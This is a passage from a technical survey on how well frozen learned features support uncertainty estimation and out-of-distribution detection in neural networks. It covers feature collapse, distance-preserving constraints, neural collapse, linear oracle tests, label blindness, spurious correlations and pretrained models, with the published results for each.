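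This scaling argument is valid for an objective that scores one choice of w together with its prior probability. The paper's proposition applies it to the marginal likelihood, where it fails if the prior is fixed, because larger features spread the model's prior predictions over a wider range and make any particular set of labels less probable. With one training point, a feature of c, a label of 1 and α = σ = 1, the marginal likelihood is the density at 1 of a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance c² + 1, which is 0.22 for c = 1 and 0.04 for c = 10. The exact marginal likelihood therefore does not generally favor inflated features, but it still does not reward ψ.

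There is a related dispute about deep kernel learning, which puts a Gaussian process on top of learned features and often trains both together on the marginal likelihood. With K for the kernel matrix of the training inputs, the logarithm of that likelihood is, up to a constant,

−½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log|K + σ²I|

The first term of the objective measures the fit to the labels, and the second penalizes complexity. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021) showed that if the kernel has an adjustable overall amplitude, the first term equals −N/2 at the best amplitude. They argued that training then improves the objective mainly by shrinking the determinant, which it can do by making the training points as correlated as possible. Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) relied on this reasoning when they wrote that the objective directly encourages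 features to collapse together.

Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, replied that the best amplitude depends on how well the kernel fits the labels, so substituting it into the complexity term makes that term depend on the fit too. They add that the original argument would also apply to a simple kernel with an adjustable length-scale, and would wrongly imply that ordinary Gaussian processes fit almost straight lines. The reply's algebra is right and undermines the claim that the objective must push points together. But K is computed only from training inputs, so the objective doesn't keep unfamiliar inputs away from familiar ones either.

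### Training for disagreement

Thakur and colleagues' remedy, LUNA, trains several linear last layers on the same features. Each of these auxiliary regressors has to fit the training labels, but the objective also subtracts a penalty for similarity:

λ Σ cos²(∇ₓfᵢ, ∇ₓfⱼ)

The sum runs over all pairs of regressors, and ∇ₓf is the gradient of a regressor's output with respect to the input. The penalty is smallest when the regressors respond to different changes in the input. After training, LUNA discards the regressors and runs Bayesian linear regression on the features.

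The earlier example in which x₁ always equals x₂ shows why the penalty could work. If φ(x) = x₁, every regressor is a multiple of x₁, so all the gradients are parallel and cos² is 1 for each pair. If φ(x) = (x₁, x₂), one regressor can use x₁ and another x₂. Both fit the data, and cos² between their gradients is 0. The penalty therefore favours the second feature map, which gave a clear warning at the input (1, −1).

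To test LUNA on real data, Thakur and colleagues removed data to create six gaps in three small regression datasets, on yachts, concrete and Boston housing. The table shows how much higher, in percent, average epistemic uncertainty was inside each gap than outside it.

| Gap in | Neural-linear | SNGP | Deep ensemble | LUNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht: Froude number | 24 ± 17 | 38 ± 64 | 27 ± 12 | 59 ± 37 |
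| Concrete: cement | −6 ± 4 | −6 ± 4 | 121 ± 27 | 56 ± 29 |
| Concrete: superplasticizer | 5 ± 6 | −3 ± 4 | 163 ± 27 | 416 ± 198 |
| Boston: rooms | −7 ± 4 | −11 ± 4 | −6 ± 11 | −11 ± 5 |
| Boston: social status | −6 ± 8 | −6 ± 5 | 19 ± 11 | 29 ± 18 |
| Boston: pupil-teacher ratio | −4 ± 6 | −7 ± 6 | 40 ± 16 | 61 ± 45 |

The ordinary neural-linear model was clearly more uncertain inside the gap in only one of six cases. In the superplasticizer gap, its typical error rose from 4.6 to 8.5 while its epistemic uncertainty rose by about 5%. LUNA and the deep ensemble were clearly more uncertain inside five of the six gaps.

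LUNA's uncertainty was a sign of missing data, though, not necessarily of error. In the pupil-teacher gap, its uncertainty rose by 61%, but its error was slightly lower than outside the gap. In the superplasticizer gap, LUNA gave the strongest warning, but its error of 10.1 was also larger than the ordinary model's.

Thakur and colleagues also ran an experiment that is more relevant to representation errors. They trained features on data from a one-dimensional function, with a gap in the inputs, then froze the features and fitted a new last layer to data from inside the gap, where the function had unexpected wiggles. The new layer fit these data easily with LUNA's features but poorly with features from ordinary training and from SNGP, even when there were more of them. Ordinary training had therefore both hidden uncertainty about the gap and failed to produce features that could describe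 the function in the gap, even when given data from it.

### Separating classes without surrounding them

Classification losses can also fail to teach a network the features it needs to express uncertainty. *BaCOUn* (Guénais, Vamvourellis et al., 2020) points out that a neural-linear classifier will be uncertain far from the data only if its posterior includes decision boundaries that surround the data. Suppose two classes occupy two small discs in a plane. With the features x₁ and x₂, a straight line between the discs classifies every training point correctly. But these features allow only straight boundaries, and nearly every line that separates the discs puts a point far behind one disc on that disc's side, so plausible classifiers agree about the point. With x₁² + x₂² as a third feature, some boundaries could be circles around a disc, and plausible classifiers would disagree about the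 distant point. The loss gives the network no reason to learn this third feature, because the first two already separate the classes.

Guénais and colleagues checked this by training a neural-linear classifier until it separated the classes well, then trying to predict from its features whether a point was out-of-distribution. This failed, but it worked when they trained a network on both tasks at once. They also found that the same architectures could express the missing uncertainty when trained differently, so they attribute the problem to the training objective rather than the architecture.

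BaCOUn first generates artificial points around the edge of the data, using a normalizing flow, a network that converts random noise into realistic data points and back. It then trains a classifier with one extra class for these points, freezes the features, and fits a Bayesian logistic regression on them. When trained on only two grades from a wine-quality dataset, the model had more epistemic uncertainty about wines from other grades, and still more about artificial outliers. MC dropout, which randomly switches off units at prediction time, detected the outliers about as well. BaCOUn's features can only be as good as the artificial points, and the evidence comes from small problems such as wine and handwritten digits. Generating useful points around the edge of a dataset of ordinary photographs would be much harder.

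### Feature collapse and distance constraints

In the extreme case, the features omit so much that clearly different inputs have nearly identical features. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) named this feature collapse in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*. In their example, each input has two standard Gaussian components, x₁ and x₂, and its label is the sign of x₁, apart from occasional errors. The best classifier ignores x₂, so the input (1, 1000) can end up with the same features as (1, 0). The training labels don't show whether x₂ is a medical measurement, for which a value of 1,000 should trigger a warning, or the temperature on a distant planet, which the network is right to ignore.

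That paper introduced Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ), the class-centre method mentioned earlier. To keep the features sensitive to the input, DUQ adds the penalty

λ(‖∇ₓ Σ K_c(x)‖² − 1)²

where K_c(x) is near 1 when the features are close to the centre of class c and falls towards 0 as they move away. This penalizes a gradient that is too small as well as one that is too large. On a toy problem, a one-sided version that only penalized large gradients gave much worse uncertainty. But van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation speculative. The penalty applies to the gradient of a single number, which points in one direction, so the features could still stay constant in every other direction. A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, which leaves 3,071 such directions.

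Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, proposed a stronger condition as part of SNGP. They asked which predictions would minimize the worst possible loss if nothing were known about inputs outside the training domain. For a broad family of loss functions, the answer is to trust the model inside the domain and give every class equal probability outside it. This requires the model to know how far an input is from the training data, so they want the feature map to be bi-Lipschitz, which means that it satisfies

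L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖

for some positive constants L₁ and L₂. The left side prevents different inputs from merging, and the right side prevents small changes in the input from causing huge changes in the features.

SNGP approximates this with two ingredients. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes x + g(x). Spectral normalization rescales each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. As a result, g can stretch distances by at most some chosen factor c. If c is below 1, g can never cancel the copy of x, and the triangle inequality gives

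(1 − c)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖x + g(x) − x′ − g(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x − x′‖

These factors multiply from layer to layer. With c = 0.5 and ten layers, the distance between features is guaranteed to be between 0.001 and 58 times the original distance. With c = 0.9, the lower factor is 10⁻¹⁰, which is too small to rule out collapse in practice.

Real image networks also depart from these assumptions. The network that van Amersfoort and colleagues used in 2021 reduces 3,072 input values to 640 features, and no continuous map can do this while keeping all possible inputs distinct. At best it can keep natural images distinct, since they fill only a small part of the input space. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) guarantees only that, under mild assumptions, residual networks approximately preserve distances in the low-frequency part of an image, meaning its broad patterns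 of light and colour. The guarantee does not cover fine detail.

### Where the constraints helped

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) introduced a feature-density method of the same name (DDU). On a residual network with spectral normalization, DDU distinguished CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.979, about the same as an ensemble of five networks (0.977). The entropy of an ordinary network's class probabilities reached 0.944, and SNGP and DUQ did no better, at 0.940 and 0.937. So constraining the network didn't guarantee an advantage over an ordinary one, and the choice of score mattered too.

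DDU did much worse on harder images. Mukhoti and colleagues tested it on networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, against ImageNet-O, a set of unfamiliar objects chosen because they fool ImageNet classifiers. The AUROC was 0.594 for one residual network and 0.632 for a wider one. An older architecture without residual connections scored 0.517, close to guessing. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ did not reach reasonable quality when trained on ImageNet or on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, until spectral normalization replaced the gradient penalty.

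Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, compared networks with and without distance constraints. The constraints reduced feature collapse, mostly because of the residual connections, and improved detection of unfamiliar inputs on simple tasks such as handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They gave no significant improvement on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a set of medical images, and they made predictions on shifted data less accurate. For example, a digit classifier that had to keep colour in its features did worse when the colours changed. Requiring the features to contain enough information to reconstruct the input, as an alternative constraint, did not prevent collapse.

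*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) found that methods of this type detected out-of-distribution data well but gave poorly calibrated probabilities as the data gradually shifted away from the training distribution.

### Input distance is not meaning

One reason for these mixed results is that distances between inputs don't always reflect differences that matter. Liu and colleagues require a "semantically meaningful" distance and argue that the two-sided constraint usually leads to one. But the residual-layer guarantee applies to the ordinary distance between pixel values. If those values range from 0 to 1, brightening every value in a 32 by 32 colour photograph by 0.02 moves the input by 1.1, and changing every value in a 3 by 3 pixel patch by 0.2 moves it by 1.0. The constraint treats these changes almost alike, even though the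 first is barely visible and the second could remove the only sign of a tumour.

A feature map can also satisfy the constraint and still shrink an important difference. The earlier map φ(x) = (x₁, x₂/20) keeps every distance between 1/20 and 1 times its original size, so it is bi-Lipschitz, yet the model built on it was confidently wrong at (1, −1).

More recent work still relies on these constraints. Hofman and colleagues include DUQ and DDU in their 2026 software library, and Gillis and Trappenberg rate SNGP as one of the strongest single-model methods. *Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) adds a bi-Lipschitz penalty to a type of model that learns from many related datasets. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* assumes that its spectrally normalized network satisfies the two-sided condition, and also tries appending the raw input to the features,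 so that φ(x) = [f(x), x]. This makes collapse impossible, because the distance between two feature vectors is at least the distance between the inputs. Appending the input may suit a table with a few meaningful columns, but for photographs it brings back the problem with pixel distances.

### Neural collapse

Classifiers that train for a long time develop another kind of collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020 and called neural collapse. The features of all training examples in a class converge to the class average, and the class averages spread out until they are equally far apart. The last-layer weights line up with these averages, so the network ends up choosing the class whose average is nearest. *MahaVar* (2026) notes that the same trends appear well before the collapse is complete. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty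 Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish neural collapse from feature collapse. Neural collapse brings together training examples of the same class, whereas feature collapse can merge any two inputs, including an unfamiliar one with a familiar one.

Neural collapse can help or harm frozen-feature uncertainty. In the regression formula, if the features of each class sit exactly at the class average, ΦᵀΦ is nonzero in at most as many directions as there are classes. With 10 classes and 640 features, the last-layer weights keep their prior variance in at least 630 directions. The formula therefore assigns high uncertainty to an unfamiliar input whose features have a large component in those directions, but very little to one whose features land on a class average.

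The experimental results are also mixed. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) measured collapse at various layers of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. More collapsed layers were better at detecting unfamiliar images (a correlation of 0.77), but their features were worse for learning new classes (−0.60). The paper proposes a penalty that keeps earlier features spread out for learning new tasks, and a fixed projection that encourages collapse in later features for detection.

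In contrast, *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) found that explicitly forcing each class into a tight cluster made detection worse. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) attributes detectors' failure to notice simple geometric differences to neural collapse, and *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes a particularly severe loss of feature dimensions when all training images come from a single domain. These conflicting findings could all be true, because tight clusters leave more empty space for unfamiliar inputs but don't ensure that those inputs land there. Harun and colleagues' result on new classes is more worrying for representation errors. They trained a new classifier on the frozen features each time, so the poor results suggest that the features had lost information the new task needed, even in layers that were good at flagging unfamiliar images.

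Some of the lost information may still be available earlier in the network. Jimenez and Katzfuss look for a layer where examples of the same class still differ but the classes are already well separated. They fit the uncertainty model to that layer, without retraining the network. In one test, they trained a network without residual connections on clear and ambiguous handwritten digits, and used feature density to distinguish the digits from pictures of clothing. The AUROC rose from 0.93 with the final features to 1.0 with the earlier ones. Their experiments also suggest that spectral normalization works partly by delaying neural collapse until the last layer. But they choose the layer using familiar data, so it may not keep unfamiliar inputs distinct. Any information lost before that layer is also still missing.

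### Pretrained features

Many users now start from a network that someone else trained on a large, varied dataset. This training should preserve more distinctions because the labels depend on more of them. Training without labels also changes which distinctions training favors. Charpentier and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet instead of CIFAR-100 raised one method's average detection score from 82 to 90 and another's from 77 to 89. The second method scored 86 without pretraining, so pretraining on CIFAR-100, the narrower dataset, made it worse. The improvement from ImageNet may overstate the benefit for unfamiliar inputs, since one of the five test sets, STL10, consists of images taken from ImageNet.

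A method can rely on pretraining without checking which differences between inputs it preserved. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header and its application to resolve semantically proximal classification* (2026) puts a Bayesian classifier on top of a pretrained vision transformer, a common type of image network. Spectral normalization limits how much the new layers can stretch distances, but the paper assumes that pretraining keeps the transformer itself from mapping different inputs to nearly the same features. That may be reasonable for objects common in the pretraining images. It is much less certain for two kinds of tissue that differ only in a fine texture, if the original task didn't depend on that texture.

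## What do tests on unfamiliar inputs show?

Testing a network on inputs from outside its training distribution can show which distinctions its feature map has kept. If a score computed from φ(x) ranks these inputs above familiar ones, the features of the two groups must differ, but the score may still fail to detect the network's mistakes. Much of the published evidence for frozen-feature uncertainty comes from such tests. So does some of the evidence for changing it, such as the detection scores that Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues report for their extended Bayesian last layer.

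### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 photographs. 900 come from the same camera as its training data, and it misclassifies 90 of those. The other 100 come from a new camera, and it misclassifies 20 of those. A perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would flag all 100 photographs from the new camera and no others. It would catch only 20 of the 110 mistakes, and 80 of its 100 warnings would be about correct predictions.

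A covariate shift, such as a change of camera, alters how inputs look but not their correct labels. A semantic shift introduces classes for which the network has no output, such as an airplane shown to a network that can only answer "cat" or "dog". Every possible answer is then wrong, so detecting that the input is unfamiliar also detects an error. Most of the experiments below use semantic shifts, but they don't test whether mistakes on familiar inputs are detected.

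Familiar inputs can also deserve high uncertainty. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined ImageNet photographs to which human annotators had given several valid labels. Classifiers were much less certain about these than about other familiar photographs. As a result, uncertainty scores were hardly useful for distinguishing them from photographs of new classes, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

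Training a network to detect new classes can make its predictions on familiar classes worse. In outlier exposure, the training set includes images from other sources, and the loss rewards the network for giving every class equal probability on those images. When Li and colleagues did this with a CIFAR-10 classifier, it became better at detecting most kinds of new class, but its accuracy on altered images of the familiar classes fell by more than 10%.

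### What a classifier's features leave out

In a simpler experiment, Li and colleagues trained a small residual network, ResNet-18, on only three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of the test images correctly. They then tried to detect photographs of dogs with the Mahalanobis distance, a common detection score:

d(x) = min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀΣ⁻¹(φ(x) − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, and Σ is the covariance of the training features around those averages. A difference therefore counts for more in a direction where the training features vary little. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The dogs almost entirely overlapped the cats in a two-dimensional plot of the features, as in the imagined example of the tabby and terrier.

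The features of cats and dogs may still have differed, because the plot shows only two directions out of hundreds, and another score might use a difference that the Mahalanobis distance misses. To estimate how much any score could detect, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of images labeled as familiar or unfamiliar. They measured its AUROC on held-out images. No real detector has such labels, so they treat the oracle's shortfall from a perfect AUROC of 1 as error that no feature-based score could remove.

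This test covered two residual networks and two vision transformers, all trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The unfamiliar images were photographs of other classes from ImageNet-OOD, photographs of wild species from iNaturalist, and images from a texture collection. On the harder sets, even the oracle could not clearly separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

Real detectors did considerably worse than the oracle, largely because they give weight to directions in feature space that don't help detection. Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the familiar and unfamiliar features together. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two transformers, it closed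 nearly all the gap to the oracle.

Irrelevant directions can hide a large shift from a distance-based score. Suppose the features of a single familiar class are Gaussian, and those of unfamiliar inputs differ only by a shift of 4 standard deviations in one direction. With 768 features, the squared distance of a familiar input averages 768, with a standard deviation of about 39. The shift adds only 16 on average, so the AUROC is about 0.61. Keeping only 32 directions, including the shifted one, reduces the standard deviation to 8 and raises the AUROC to about 0.88. A linear oracle that uses the exact direction reaches 0.998. The features contain an almost perfect signal in all three cases, but the distance weights every direction equally, so it mostly measures ordinary variation.

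A user also can't choose the right directions in advance. For one transformer, the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and wild species much worse. Fitting the familiar features more accurately doesn't solve the problem either. When Li and colleagues gradually replaced Σ with the identity matrix, the model fit the familiar features less and less well, but its detection of ImageNet-OOD improved at every step.

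Scores based on the network's output also failed in some cases. In a test of 14 networks on the three unfamiliar sets, the researchers set a threshold on the highest class probability so that 95% of familiar images would pass. On average, 66.5% of the unfamiliar images passed too. On striped textures, every output-based score they tried performed about as well as guessing.

Larger models reduced these errors but did not remove them. The largest of the twelve models in Li and colleagues' scaling experiment was a version of DINOv2, an image network trained without labels on 142 million images. Its oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was still more than 5 percentage points below perfect.

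### Is a linear oracle a fair test?

The oracle's shortfall is not necessarily irreducible, because a linear classifier can only separate groups with a flat boundary. Suppose there is a single feature, with values near −1 for one familiar class, near 1 for the other, and near 0 for unfamiliar inputs. Any linear score ranks the unfamiliar inputs above one familiar class and below the other, so its AUROC is 0.5. The distance to the nearest training example separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones perfectly.

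This is less likely to happen with hundreds of features, because a flat boundary can then separate two groups in many more ways. At every model size, the best of six ordinary detectors, some of them nonlinear, also scored below the oracle, but those detectors had no examples of the unfamiliar images. A nonlinear classifier trained on the same examples as the oracle would give a better estimate of the limit and might outperform the oracle.

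The oracle could also overstate how much information the features have lost. It learns from a finite sample, so it won't find exactly the best boundary, and some photographs may be ambiguous even to a person. The 5% for DINOv2 is therefore better read as an estimate of what a linear classifier failed to separate than as proof that the features lack the information.

For representation errors, however, a linear test is appropriate because the last layer is also linear. If a linear classifier can't separate dog features from cat features even with plenty of labelled dogs, retraining the last layer with a new "dog" output won't separate them either. The oracle is therefore a more reliable test of what a better last layer could fix than of what a detector could notice.

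### More training data can weaken the warning

Li and colleagues also tested last-layer Laplace. They froze the features of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and fitted a new last layer to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, the posterior narrowed and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection got worse, until it was close to that of an ordinary last layer with a single best set of weights.

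The feature map did not change, so the unfamiliar inputs were no harder to distinguish by their features at the end than at the beginning. The decline came from the same narrowing of the posterior that the earlier bound predicts for regression, which here occurred in a classifier with real image features. The method lost its advantage over an ordinary classifier but did not become worse than one.

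From this, Li and colleagues conclude more broadly that epistemic uncertainty is different from unfamiliarity. With unlimited familiar data, they argue, the posterior collapses onto one set of weights and epistemic uncertainty vanishes, but unfamiliar inputs still exist. The posterior does collapse for a last layer whose training data cover every direction in feature space, but the weight on a feature like ψ, which is zero at all the training inputs, would keep its prior uncertainty. The argument is therefore stronger against frozen-feature methods than against epistemic uncertainty in general.

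### Features learned without labels

A network can learn features from images without labels for the user's task, for example by predicting how far a photograph has been rotated. The features it learns may differ from those the task requires. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove that when they differ, detection of unfamiliar inputs must fail in some circumstances, a result they call label blindness.

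Suppose an input x consists of two statistically independent parts, x₁ and x₂. The training task y₁ depends only on x₁, while the label y₂ that separates familiar classes from unfamiliar ones depends only on x₂. In the rotation example, x₁ might be the angle of a photographed face and x₂ its expression. Write I(a; b) for the mutual information between a and b, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The theorem assumes that the features keep everything in x that helps to predict y₁ and, subject to that, minimize

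I(x; φ(x)) − βI(φ(x); y₁)

where β sets the value of predictive information relative to the cost of storing information. All feature maps that keep everything relevant to y₁ have the same second term, so the best of them stores the least information overall. Anything it stored about x₂ would increase the first term with no benefit. The features therefore satisfy I(φ(x); x₂) = 0, and they contain no information about y₂.

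Choosing the training data by y₂ doesn't help. If researchers train only on happy and sad faces, the distribution of angles stays the same, because angle and expression are independent. Angry faces therefore have the same distribution of features as happy and sad ones, so every score computed from those features has an AUROC of 0.5.

To extend the argument to features that contain a little information about the label, Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality. With k possible labels and an error rate e, it states that

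H_b(e) + e log(k − 1) ≥ H(y₂) − I(φ(x); y₂)

where H(y₂) is the entropy of the label and H_b(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. With seven equally common expressions, H(y₂) is 2.81 bits. If the features contain no information about expression, any method of naming it must be wrong at least six times out of seven, the same as guessing. If they contain half a bit, it must still be wrong about 51% of the time. This limits how well a classifier can name the expression, so it is only indirect evidence about detecting a new one.

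The assumption of minimal features is probably the least realistic. Ordinary training losses have no explicit term for the information a network stores, and networks often keep details that the task doesn't require. The proof also applies when y₁ is a set of human labels, because minimal features still omit whatever is independent of those labels. Labels help when they make the network learn distinctions that also separate new classes from old ones.

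To test this, Yang and colleagues held out a random quarter of the classes in a dataset, trained on the rest, and tried to detect images from the held-out classes. They call this adjacent OOD detection, because the familiar and unfamiliar images can be very similar. One dataset had 7 facial expressions, another 196 car models and a third 101 kinds of food. The table shows the AUROC for several methods, averaged over three random splits.

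| Method | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled training, highest class probability | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis distance | 0.550 | 0.527 | 0.644 |
| Rotation prediction, Mahalanobis distance | 0.466 | 0.507 | 0.507 |
| Diffusion model, reconstruction error | 0.547 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| CLIPN, pretrained on captioned images | 0.442 | 0.811 | 0.849 |

SimCLR trains a network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image. It did little better than guessing on faces and cars, but its result on food shows that these networks' features contained some information about the labels. When the researchers held out CIFAR-10 classes, which look less alike, SimCLR with a nearest-neighbour score reached 0.776, compared with 0.853 for training with labels.

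The same SimCLR features were almost useless for detecting an unfamiliar expression, but they distinguished faces from CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 0.997. A user who saw only the CIFAR-10 result would overestimate how well the features detect unfamiliar inputs, and many standard benchmarks resemble that easier test. Labelled training also performed poorly on the expression test. Its AUROC of 0.708 means that in about three in ten comparisons between a face with a familiar expression and one with an unfamiliar expression, it rated the familiar one as less familiar.

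### When the background predicts the label

A network may also learn a feature that predicts the training labels for the wrong reason. If most photographs of waterbirds show water, a classifier can do well by recognizing water. Researchers call this a spurious correlation, because it can disappear when the setting changes. This makes detection difficult, because an empty lake has the feature the network relies on but contains no bird.

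*On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021) was an early systematic study. It used Waterbirds, a dataset of landbirds and waterbirds shown against land or water, and varied how often the background matched the bird. The unfamiliar images were landscapes without birds. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 and set a threshold on the energy score, which is computed from the network's outputs, so that 95% of familiar images would pass. When the background matched the bird half the time, the landscapes' pass rate averaged 59.9%. When it matched 90% of the time, the pass rate averaged 74.4%, and the average AUROC fell from 0.885 to 0.798. The landscape pass rates varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points.

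The network's errors usually matched the background. On average, the network classified 93.9% of the unfamiliar images with water as waterbirds and 80.7% of those with land as landbirds. In a similar test, a network learned to recognize grey hair from photographs in which most of the grey-haired people were men. It then classified 86.5% of bald men as having grey hair.

Ming and colleagues also give a simple model of how this can happen. The network's features combine genuine signals of the class with background signals z_e, and both are Gaussian. For an input whose other features give no evidence for either class, the predicted probability of class 1 is

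σ(2β pᵀz_e + log(η/(1 − η)))

where σ is the logistic function, p is a direction in which the background predicts the label, β is the strength of that relationship, and η is the share of training examples in class 1. If the classes are equally common and β pᵀz_e is 2.3, the network is 99% confident about an input with no relevant object in it. A stronger background signal can raise this confidence as close to 100% as one likes. The result shows that such inputs can exist, but not how often they occur.

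Scores computed from the features detected unrelated images much better than output scores did. When the background matched the bird 70% of the time, a threshold on the highest class probability wrongly accepted 47.5% of unrelated images, such as house numbers and indoor scenes, as familiar. A threshold on the Mahalanobis distance accepted only 0.8%. For landscapes without birds, the share accepted fell only from 74.7% to 69.4%. The features of the bald men lay between the two familiar groups and partly overlapped them, an arrangement that a linear oracle can miss.

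Newer work shows that a detector's performance depends heavily on the features it starts from. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven detectors on features from a pretrained ResNet-50. On Waterbirds, a detector using distance to the nearest training features reached an AUROC of 0.986, while one using the highest class probability reached only 0.623. The features separated empty landscapes from those with a bird, so much of the problem there was in how the last layer used them.

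On the bald men, eight of the eleven detectors scored below 0.5, so they tended to rank the bald men as more familiar than the actual test images. The best detector scored 0.578. These photographs have noisy labels, which may explain part of the failure. Ming and colleagues had reached 0.831 with the Mahalanobis distance and a network trained on the hair task itself. The two experiments used different networks and settings, but a plausible explanation for the higher score is that learning to recognize hair colour preserved information about hair that the general features lacked.

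Training on the task doesn't always help, though. On Waterbirds, Zohrabi and colleagues found that fine-tuning the whole network generally made detection worse, especially for scores based on features. Their own method, SPROD, works without changing the feature map. It splits each class into the examples that a nearest-average classifier gets right and those it gets wrong, then averages each group separately. Images of waterbirds on land can therefore have their own average, and they distort the average for typical waterbirds less. SPROD's mean AUROC over five datasets was 0.850, compared with 0.803 for the nearest-neighbour score, but it reached only 0.616 on the bald men, where better use of the features could not make up for the information they lacked.

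*Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024) describes a method that changes the training instead. It creates artificial outliers by altering the object in a training image while preserving its surroundings, so that the surroundings alone no longer make an image look familiar.

### Larger and more varied pretraining

The strongest evidence for frozen features comes from large pretrained networks. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) tests three sizes of DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, using a version of the Mahalanobis distance that needs no labels because it has one average for all the familiar data. The table gives the AUROC for each size. SSB-hard and NINCO contain images of new classes that are difficult to distinguish from ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-200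 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
| ImageNet-200 and SSB-hard | 0.714 | 0.795 | 0.865 |
| ImageNet-200 and NINCO | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.983 |

On the two ImageNet tests, which are difficult, the average AUROC rose from 0.707 to 0.887 as model size increased. Detection of house numbers became slightly worse with size, but it was already close to perfect. Results for language models were more mixed. On requests to a digital assistant that fell outside its known categories, the AUROC rose from 0.856 for the smallest of the three Qwen3 models tested to 0.903 for the largest, compared with 0.791 for BERT, an older model. But on a test that distinguished film reviews from other text, BERT scored 0.965 and the largest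 Qwen3 model 0.951.

The type of pretraining matters as well as its scale. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared networks of the same architecture without fine-tuning. It set a threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet images and measured the share of unfamiliar images that also passed, averaged over four sets of unfamiliar images. The share was 29.3% for DINOv2 with a nearest-neighbour score and 54.2% for SigLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 keeps more detail because part of its training involves filling in hidden parts of an image, whereas matching a caption rarely requires such detail.

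They also found that fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet made detection worse on three of the four sets. The narrower task may have removed distinctions that the original training had preserved. The finding also weakens an older view that detecting similar classes well requires fine-tuning. In Barkley and colleagues' test, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, a frozen DINOv3 network with a more complex score reached 0.943, close to the results of fine-tuned networks.

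Some of the benefit of pretraining may arise because the pretraining data already include the supposedly unfamiliar classes. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that detection generally improved with ImageNet accuracy. Among the most accurate networks, however, detection was much better in those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, even though their accuracy was almost the same. ImageNet-21K is a larger collection that includes the source images of ImageNet-OOD. This better detection is useful if the pretraining data include the classes that will turn up later, but it is weaker evidence that a network would detect something new to both its pretraining and its final task.

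Barkley and colleagues compared the Mahalanobis distance with ReSCOPED, a score that uses a small diffusion model to measure how typical a feature vector is of its neighbourhood. On the ImageNet tests, the gap between them shrank from 0.093 for the small network to 0.005 for the large one. They conclude that the choice of detector matters less as features improve. But both detectors learn only from familiar data and could miss the same inputs. In Li and colleagues' scaling experiment, a large gap remained between the best ordinary detector and the oracle, and choosing the right feature directions closed much of it. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) also found that no single method worked consistently across pretrained models.

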